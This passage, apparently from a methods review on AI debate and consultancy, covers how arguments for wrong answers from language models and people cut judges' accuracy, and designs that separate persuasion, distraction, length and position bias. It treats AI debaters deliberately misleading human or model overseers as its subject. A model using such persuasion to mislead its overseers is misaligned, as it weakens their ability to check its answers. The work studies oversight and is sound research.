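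Paying people for right answers doesn't stop them from being persuaded of wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was also paid for success. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz-takers were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people who took the quiz alone. Human persuaders lowered accuracy by about half as much. When Claude argued for right answers, accuracy rose by about 12 points.

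The design compares separate groups, so it measures the average effect and can't count the correct answers that individuals lost. Some quiz-takers who were misled on a question would have got it wrong anyway. The loss of known answers could be larger than 15 points if misleading arguments sometimes made people suspicious enough to correct a wrong answer.

### Reading time and fatigue

Judges who are short of time can end a debate too early. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges decided when a debate should end, and each further round slightly reduced their score. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and ended the debate at once, before anyone could challenge their new view. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases.

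The earliest of these experiments, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. It followed up a study that had found no benefit from a single argument for each side. The team reused that study's arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each question about a story, and hired writers to rebut them. Sixteen judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per verdict. They saw excerpts from the story and could look through the story itself, and in half of the conditions they also saw the written arguments. Judges could abstain, and in a second version of the payment scheme abstaining was the better choice unless they were at least 75% sure.

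| After the rebuttals | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incentive, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary incentive, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges under the ordinary incentive were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them, while judges under the strong incentive were right 83% of the time either way. None of the differences between having and not having arguments was significant, but 16 judges were too few to reliably detect a three-point loss.

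The null result is still informative because these judges could check the story for themselves. In the later experiments, where the debaters were their only source, people did gain from debates about similar stories.

Reading arguments also takes time away from reading the story. In the pilot, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments, 56 on the rebuttals, and 117 once they could see the story. The five-minute limit gave most of them enough time, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges under real time pressure. But under a tighter limit, a person who reads two arguments and two rebuttals might never get to the passage that decides the question. A language model doesn't have this problem because it processes the whole prompt.

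Tired judges may well have lost some correct answers. A session on the COVID-19 claims took about 11 minutes, and judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, so a person who did both would have spent almost three hours judging. But fatigue from repeated sessions can't be the main reason consultancy misled people, because the participants in Carro and colleagues' study judged only one session each and lost the same share of answers to consultants as the mainstream COVID-19 judges did, about 23%.

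Published figures may understate how much poor attention affects everyday judging. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and some others to balance the groups. These exclusions are sensible in an experiment about arguments, but a company that pays people to rate thousands of answers can't always discard the verdicts of everyone who skimmed the text.

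### Distraction that changes the pull of an argument

An old social psychology experiment suggests that inattention and persuasion, treated so far as separate causes of error, are often connected in people. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a message while recording where marks flashed on a screen, and made the flashes more frequent to increase distraction. Some students heard a message that was easy to argue against, and others heard one that was hard to argue against.

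Distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong one less so. The explanation is that people silently respond to an argument as they listen, and how much they accept depends on those thoughts. These are mostly objections when the argument is weak and mostly supportive when it is strong, and distraction interrupts them in both cases.

A judge who knows the right answer is usually in the same position as the students who heard the weak message. The judge can raise objections to a poor argument, given the time and attention to recall them. Anything that uses up attention, such as a long transcript, a deadline or the tenth session of the day, makes a poor argument more likely to persuade the judge. It also makes a sound argument for the right answer less persuasive, because the judge is less likely to think through why it is sound.

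This may partly explain why debate mainly prevented losses, since an opponent supplies the objections. The explanation is untested because the experiments with people did not vary attention and the presence of an opponent together.

Interrupted objections also make it harder to tell distraction from persuasion. The usual test is whether the errors depend on which answer the text supports. If load works by interrupting objections, it does the most harm when the text supports the wrong answer, so errors caused by distraction look like errors caused by persuasion. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in language models, where meaningless padding made an argument more persuasive, but the mechanism may be different.

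Suppose a person knows that Jupiter has a shorter day than Mercury, and a consultant points out that Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days. The person answers correctly if they notice that this is the length of Mercury's year, not its day, and otherwise switches to Mercury. They notice 90% of the time when they are fresh and the text is short, but 60% of the time when the same argument comes at the end of a long, tiring transcript. Neutral text of the same length, with no argument in it, causes no errors.

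| What the person reads | Errors |
|---|---|
| Long neutral text | 0% |
| Short text with the argument | 10% |
| Long text with the argument | 40% |

A reader who compares the first and last rows will attribute all 40 points to persuasion, and one who compares the last two will attribute 30 of those points to length. Both are correct, because the 30 extra errors occur only when the argument and the load are both present, so they can't be divided between the two. A filler control with human judges can therefore show that length alone is harmless and still miss most of the harm length does when combined with an argument.

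## Experiments that separate the causes

At least five things change between a judge's answer before a debate and its answer afterwards. The judge answers a second time, follows a different prompt, reads more text, learns that somebody disagrees and reads reasons for the wrong answer. To find out which of these turned a correct answer into a wrong one, an experimenter has to change them one at a time, with the same judge and the same questions.

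### One set of questions, nine texts

The experimenter first needs questions that the judge reliably answers correctly. One way is to ask each question 32 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and keep those the judge gets right at least 28 times. The judge then answers each question again with different text in the space where the arguments would go. The instructions and the answer format stay the same, and the judge either sees its earlier verdict every time or never. For the question about Jupiter and Mercury, the texts could be:

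| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| No text | The same prompt with the arguments removed |
| Neutral filler | 150 words on how astronomers name planets |
| Another question's transcript | 150 words arguing that one river is longer than another |
| Bare assertion | "The answer is Mercury." |
| Short wrong argument | 40 words on Mercury's 88-day orbit and Jupiter's twelve-year one |
| Long wrong argument | The same facts, reworded to fill 150 words |

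The assertion and the two arguments also need versions in favour of Jupiter, which makes nine texts. Showing each with the options in both orders gives 18 prompts per question, or 18,000 verdicts for 1,000 questions, which is a small job for a language model. A person would remember the question, so each human judge can see it in only one condition, and an experiment with people needs many more judges.

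| Compare | With | To isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The judge's earlier correct answers | Chance and the change of prompt |
| Neutral filler | No text | Length |
| Another question's transcript | Neutral filler | Confusion from argument about something else |
| Bare assertion | No text | Contradiction without reasons |
| Short argument | Bare assertion | Reasons |
| Long argument | Short argument | Length added to an argument |
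| Right answer listed second | Right answer listed first | Position bias |
| Argument for the right answer | Argument for the wrong one | Persuasion, by its direction |

A reply from Jupiter's advocate can follow any of the wrong arguments, and the change in accuracy then measures what the opponent contributes.

### Which effects change sign

Arguing for the other answer reverses the effect of persuasion, and swapping the order reverses the effect of position bias. Neither change reverses distraction, which lowers accuracy on known questions whichever way the text points. In log-odds, with *K* for the judge's lead without any text, the three effects add up as

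log-odds of the right answer = *K* − *D* + *P·s* + *B·o*

Here *D* is distraction, *P* is persuasion and *B* is position bias. The sign *s* is +1 if the text argues for the right answer and −1 if it argues for the wrong one, and *o* is +1 if the right answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. Suppose a judge has *K* = 3.0, which corresponds to 95.3% accuracy, with *D* = 0.5, *P* = 1.2 and *B* = 0.4.

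| Text argues for | Right answer listed | Log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | First | 4.1 | 98.4% |
| Right answer | Second | 3.3 | 96.4% |
| Wrong answer | First | 1.7 | 84.6% |
| Wrong answer | Second | 0.9 | 71.1% |

These four results and the unassisted accuracy are enough to calculate all three effects. The four log-odds average 2.5, and *D* is the drop from the unassisted 3.0, or 0.5. The two cells with an argument for the right answer average 3.7 and the other two average 1.3, and *P* is half the difference, or 1.2. *B* is half the difference between the two orders, or 0.4.

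The calculation assumes that the arguments for the right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If the argument for Jupiter added 1.6 and the argument for Mercury subtracted only 0.8, the average would rise by 0.4 and distraction would seem to be 0.1 instead of 0.5. This is a realistic worry because Kenton and colleagues found that the right answer was usually easier to argue for. The neutral filler gives a second estimate of distraction that doesn't depend on how strong the arguments are.

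A score well below chance is the easiest to interpret, because distraction can't produce it, and neither can position bias once the experimenter averages over both answer orders. If the judge gets 35 of 100 known questions right after reading arguments for the wrong answers, something in those arguments led it to choose them, because a guesser would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. That something may not have been the reasons given. GPT-4o mini kept only 16.9% of its correct answers when Zhang, Ding and colleagues had it read a bare insistence on the wrong one. A score above chance doesn't rule out persuasion, since persuasion may have caused every error made by a judge that scores 78%.

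### Dividing up a 26-point loss

Suppose the judge got every question right when the experimenter selected them, and then scored as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy | Loss from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100% | |
| No text | 97% | 3 points: chance |
| Bare assertion of the wrong answer | 90% | 7 points: assertion |
| Short wrong argument | 78% | 12 points: reasons |
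| Long wrong argument | 74% | 4 points: added length |

The four losses total 26 points. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed all 26 to persuasion.

The judge scored 95% with neutral filler as long as the long argument, so length lowered accuracy by two points without an argument and by four points with one. The extra two-point drop occurs only when length and an argument are combined, and there is no rule for dividing it between them. Counting length first would attribute two points to length and 21 to the argument, instead of four and 19.

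Length and argument therefore interact, at least when one counts in percentage points. A logistic model, which predicts log-odds instead, gives a different picture. Let *S* be 1 if the text asserts the wrong answer, *R* be 1 if it also gives reasons, and *L* be 1 if it is long, with each of them 0 otherwise. The model that matches the five conditions is

log-odds of the right answer = 3.48 − 1.28·*S* − 0.93·*R* − 0.53·*L* + 0.31·*R·L*

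For the long argument this gives 3.48 − 1.28 − 0.93 − 0.53 + 0.31 = 1.05, or 74%. The last term, the interaction, is positive because length does less harm on the log-odds scale when there is an argument, lowering the log-odds by 0.22 instead of 0.53.

Both descriptions of the invented judge are correct. Going from 97% to 95% raises the odds of an error by a factor of 1.7, while going from 78% to 74% raises them by a factor of 1.25. The second drop is larger in percentage points because the argument has already left the judge close to undecided on many more answers, so a weak push changes more of them. Percentages are the right measure of how many answers the judge loses, but an experimenter who wants to know whether padding makes the argument itself more convincing should look at the log-odds. Without the interaction term, the model predicts 68% for the long argument, so only a result below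 68% would suggest that padding strengthened it.

The comparison between assertion and reasons also depends on the scale. The judge lost more correct answers to reasons than to assertion (12 against 7), but assertion moved the log-odds further, because the judge was almost certain beforehand.

With real data, the experimenter would add a term for the order of the options and a separate baseline for each question, because the judge knows some answers more firmly than others. The model also needs some wrong answers in every condition, because 100% accuracy gives infinite log-odds. This is one reason to use the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts when they are available.

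### How many questions each comparison needs

As in McNemar's test, only the questions on which the two verdicts differ count. Let *m* be the share of questions with different verdicts and *δ* the net difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% level, the experimenter needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*m* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

questions, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal curve. The table applies this to the invented judge, with guesses for *m*.

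| Comparison | Net difference | Verdicts that differ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion and short argument | 12 points | 18% | 90 |
| Short and long argument | 4 points | 10% | 480 |
| No text and neutral filler | 2 points | 5% | 970 |
| Extra cost of length when there is an argument | 2 points | 10% and 5% | 2,900 |

The last row needs so many because it is a difference between two differences, and the noise in both adds up, assuming the two vary independently.

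A hundred questions are enough to show that arguments lower judges' accuracy more than assertions do, but far too few to detect small effects of length or an interaction. Carro and colleagues used 100 questions, Dutta and Moharir used 100 pairs of responses, and the easy part of JUPE, Cai and colleagues' benchmark of image questions, has 70. Elasky and colleagues used nearly a thousand programming problems. For the two pairs of models that showed no gain from debate, they calculated that they could reliably detect differences as small as 3.3 points for one pair and 4.6 for the other. They therefore conclude only that debate brought no gain larger than three to five points.

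Asking the judge 20 times about each of 100 questions measures its accuracy on those questions very precisely, but a few of them may happen to have unusually convincing wrong answers. Only adding more questions can average that out.

Finding enough known questions is also hard. In the experiment by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, all eleven models could answer 920 of the 2,000 questions. At that rate, finding 2,900 known questions would require about 6,300 candidates. It would require at least 14,000 for the small models that Dutta, Patil and Bajaj tested, using their stricter rule for what counts as known.

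### Filler and summaries

Text intended as neutral can still affect a judge's verdict. In JUPE, an explanation written for a different question made all 14 judges much more likely to reject the proposed answer. If Cai and colleagues had used it as their neutral baseline, they would have found that a plain justification cut the rejection of wrong answers by 45 points, rather than the 13 points they found against no explanation.

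Filler meant only to distract the judge may also bias its answer. Forcing the judge to choose between two answers removes part of this problem, because a judge that has become generally suspicious can't reject both. But if the filler appears under the name of one answer's advocate, the judge may infer that the advocate has no better case, so the filler should not be attributed to anyone. The experimenter can also test the filler on questions the judge doesn't know, where a slight hint would show up most clearly. If the filler shifts those answers towards one option, it isn't neutral.

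Filler can also be too easy to ignore. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) is about how well models handle questions from people without a lawyer, who tend to include irrelevant facts. In one test, the researchers put a legal multiple-choice question between two blocks of 10 or 30 irrelevant sentences. In another, they inserted two filler sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices. They chose filler unrelated to the law as a best case, because earlier research had found that models cope better with completely unrelated text.

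A small loss from such filler is therefore a lower limit on distraction. A second filler about Mercury's craters and Jupiter's moons would be a harder test, because it is on topic but irrelevant to the length of a day. A judge can skip a block of filler, but interleaved filler separates the parts of the question, so the judge can lose track of the question itself.

Shortening a transcript is a worse test of length than padding it, because a summary usually loses some of the reasons too. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up fewer right answers when half of the opposing argument was removed. But the cut argument was shorter, lacked some steps of the reasoning, and came with a warning in the prompt that parts were missing. Any of these could have made it less convincing.

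Adding rounds to a debate changes its content as well as its length. Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, became significantly less accurate after two rounds of debate, while accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds. They suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time, and that better quotations from the other side would reduce the decline. For consultancy, they suggest that a judge that keeps asking questions defers less to the consultant. The longer debates might also have overloaded a weak judge. The experiment doesn't test this, but padding a two-round debate to the length of a six-round one would.

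Padding must not change the claims. To check this, the experimenter can have a model list the claims in the short and long versions and discard any pair whose lists differ. Repeating the conclusion should be a separate condition, because in a test by Zhao and colleagues, repetition persuaded models more than meaningless padding did.

### Who writes the wrong argument, and against whom

The 12 points that the invented judge lost to reasons depend on how good the reasons were. A model trained to be honest may argue half-heartedly for Mercury or hint that it doesn't believe its own argument. If so, the experiment would underestimate what a willing deceiver could do. The same problem arises when the writer is bad at lying, as GPT-4 was in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues.

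Rating arguments for quality may not show how persuasive they are. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, a study of moral dilemmas, models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already preferred. But in direct comparisons, their arguments against their own preferences received higher quality ratings.

One solution is to use sincere mistakes. Kim and Khashabi took their objections from models that had actually reached a different answer, so that the objections would resemble an honest user's. Most of JUPE's wrong answers are also a model's own errors. But questions that a capable model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is less likely to know the answer. For questions the judge knows, the experimenter will usually have to request arguments for wrong answers. Using several writers and keeping the most misleading argument for each question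 gives a better idea of the worst case than using a single writer.

It also matters whether the text always contradicts the judge, because Dutta and Moharir's challenges overturned far more verdicts when they always contradicted it. On known questions, an experiment that uses only arguments for the wrong answer always contradicts the judge too. A judge that saw many such questions in one conversation could learn that the text is always wrong, or that the user always wants a change. Including arguments for the right answer prevents both.

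In a longer exchange, the experimenter should record the verdict after every message, because a verdict can change and then change back. Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 verdicts three times in a row. After the judge heard a doubt, 10% of the verdicts differed from the original. That share rose to 39% after an appeal to experts and fell to 19% after a message with reasons. In all, 27 of the 59 verdicts (46%) changed at least once, but fewer than half of those still differed from the original after the third challenge. Zhang, Ding and colleagues counted a question as wrong from the first change onwards, which would have given a figure of 46% here.

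### Content and wording in legal arguments

An argument consists of the points it makes and the way it presents them. JUPE held the evidence fixed and varied the rhetoric. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) instead varied what the writer knew. It used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, decided the cases after reading one argument per side.

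Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side of each case, so any advocate that won more than half the time must have done so because of its arguments. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

In one version of the experiment, the advocates knew only the facts and the central legal question. In the other, they also had a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates won because they thought of better points, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up. With the summary, the advocates' identity had less effect on 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was significant.

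Suttle and Lillis ran a more direct test in which a model argued against itself and only one side had the summary. Across two advocates and four judges, the side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations, which would happen by luck once in 256 times. The gains were modest. With the summary, GPT-4o won 61% of its cases on average and GPT-5.1, the stronger advocate, won 54%. The legal points therefore explain part of an advocate's success and probably less than half of the gap between a weak advocate and a strong one. A better advocate may also choose its points better or apply them more exactly to the facts, so the rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to rhetoric.

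This evidence can't show a judge losing an answer it knew. Experienced judges had disagreed about every one of these cases, so no verdict counts as wrong, and a model that changes its mind after a better argument may be doing what a judge should. An experimenter could use questions whose answers the judge knows. A weak and a strong model would each supply points for the wrong answer, and then each would write up both sets of points. Comparing the four arguments would separate the effect of the points from that of the wording.

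Without right answers, it is also hard to interpret a judge's resistance to persuasion. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed to be among the hardest judges to sway when it heard both sides, but it changed its mind 82% of the time when it heard only the side opposed to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis infer that it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one, and so chose almost at random between two. Known questions would avoid this confusion, because a judge that sticks to what it knows stays right, while one that picks at random falls towards 50% accuracy.

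Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, again depending on the judge. Some of these changes would happen by chance, so Suttle and Lillis compared them with how often each judge repeated its usual verdict when there were no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, did so 97% of the time. Two of its verdicts would therefore differ by chance at most 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 6% of the time, and reversing the order changed 18%. Magistral Small repeated its usual verdict only 71% of the time, so chance could change up to 41% of its verdicts, more than the 38% observed. The ideal control would repeat the same two arguments in the same order, because a judge may be less consistent when it has two arguments to weigh.

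In the same study, showing judges their earlier verdicts had different effects on different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when the opposing argument stood alone, and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to the model's own decision. GPT-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 17% to 11%. An experimenter can't assume that a visible verdict makes a judge less likely to change its decision, as it did with Gemma 3 12B, and has to show the verdict in every condition or in none.

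### Reading transcripts and measuring confidence

Reading transcripts can suggest causes that the experimenter hadn't thought to test. Elasky and colleagues looked at programming problems where the judge accepted a solution after a short debate but rejected it after the full one. Both debaters considered the solution correct and nobody argued for the judge's final verdict, so persuasion could not explain it. The judge had invented test cases that the solution supposedly failed, often making arithmetic mistakes. Its prompt told it to work through an example itself and to treat the proposer's defence as biased.

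The researchers then removed four blocks of such instructions and ran the judge again. Although they had found the mistakes in debates, the judge's macro-F1 score there hardly changed, going from 0.83 to 0.85, while in consultancy it rose from 0.69 to 0.77. With a larger judge, neither score moved by more than 0.02. The researchers had correctly identified the instructions as a source of errors by reading transcripts, but only the second run showed where those errors were common.

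Readers of the transcripts should see lost and kept answers mixed together, without knowing which condition each came from. Otherwise a feature that is equally common in both, such as a confident tone, will look like a cause. The samples also need to be large. Elasky and colleagues scored 51 to 89 verdicts for each combination of models and protocol, which leaves a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. Samples of that size are enough to establish a fall in checking from 82% to 16%, but not to compare judges with similar results.

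A judge's explanation is weaker evidence of why it changed its verdict than the transcript is. When Dutta and Moharir's judges reversed a verdict, the overlap between the old and new justifications averaged 0.23 out of 1. The judges mostly gave new reasons instead of identifying a mistake in the old ones, so their explanations may not reflect what changed their minds.

Confidence reveals shifts that are too small to change the verdict. Michael and colleagues measured how much a judge learned from a debate in bits, as

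information = log₂(final probability of the right answer / initial probability)

A judge that raises its probability for the correct answer from 50% to 80% gains 0.68 bits. A judge that knows Jupiter is right but drops from 95% to 79% after hearing the case for Mercury loses 0.27 bits, although it still answers correctly. Every question contributes to this measure, not only those where the verdict changes, so an experimenter can detect a weak effect with fewer questions.

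Where possible, a language model's probabilities should come from the model itself or from repeated sampling. Dutta and Moharir's judges always stated high confidence, but it dropped in 81% of the reversals, so the change in confidence was more useful than its level. People can become more confident without learning anything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultancy tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong. Their final judgements had a correlation of 0.41 with the truth after debates and 0.20 after consultancy.

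### Which studies ran which conditions

The table covers studies that ran at least one of the conditions. A dash means a study either left the condition out or doesn't describe it. "Bare assertion" includes showing the judge a proposed answer with nothing said in its favour.

| Study | Known questions | Second unassisted answer | Neutral filler | Another question's text | Bare assertion | Wrong argument | Padded argument | Both orders |
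|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 70 of 250 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | All | – | Two models | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Factual part | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutta and Moharir | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kim and Khashabi | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kumaran and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
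| Elasky and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kenton and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Suttle and Lillis | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

Some studies selected known questions and others collected a second unassisted answer, but none did both. None included both neutral filler and a padded argument, the two conditions needed to tell whether length makes an argument more persuasive.

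Comparing results across studies is a poor substitute for testing the causes in one experiment, because the same sensitivity to extra text can change a judge's error rate by very different amounts depending on where that rate starts. Padding an argument seems to have had a far larger effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment than a neutral paragraph had on GPT-4o in the one by Zhang, Ding and colleagues. The padding raised the share of persuaded models from 46% to 62%, which is a change of 0.65 in log-odds. A fall in accuracy from, say, 99% to 98% is a change of 0.70, so a judge could be equally sensitive to extra text in both experiments.
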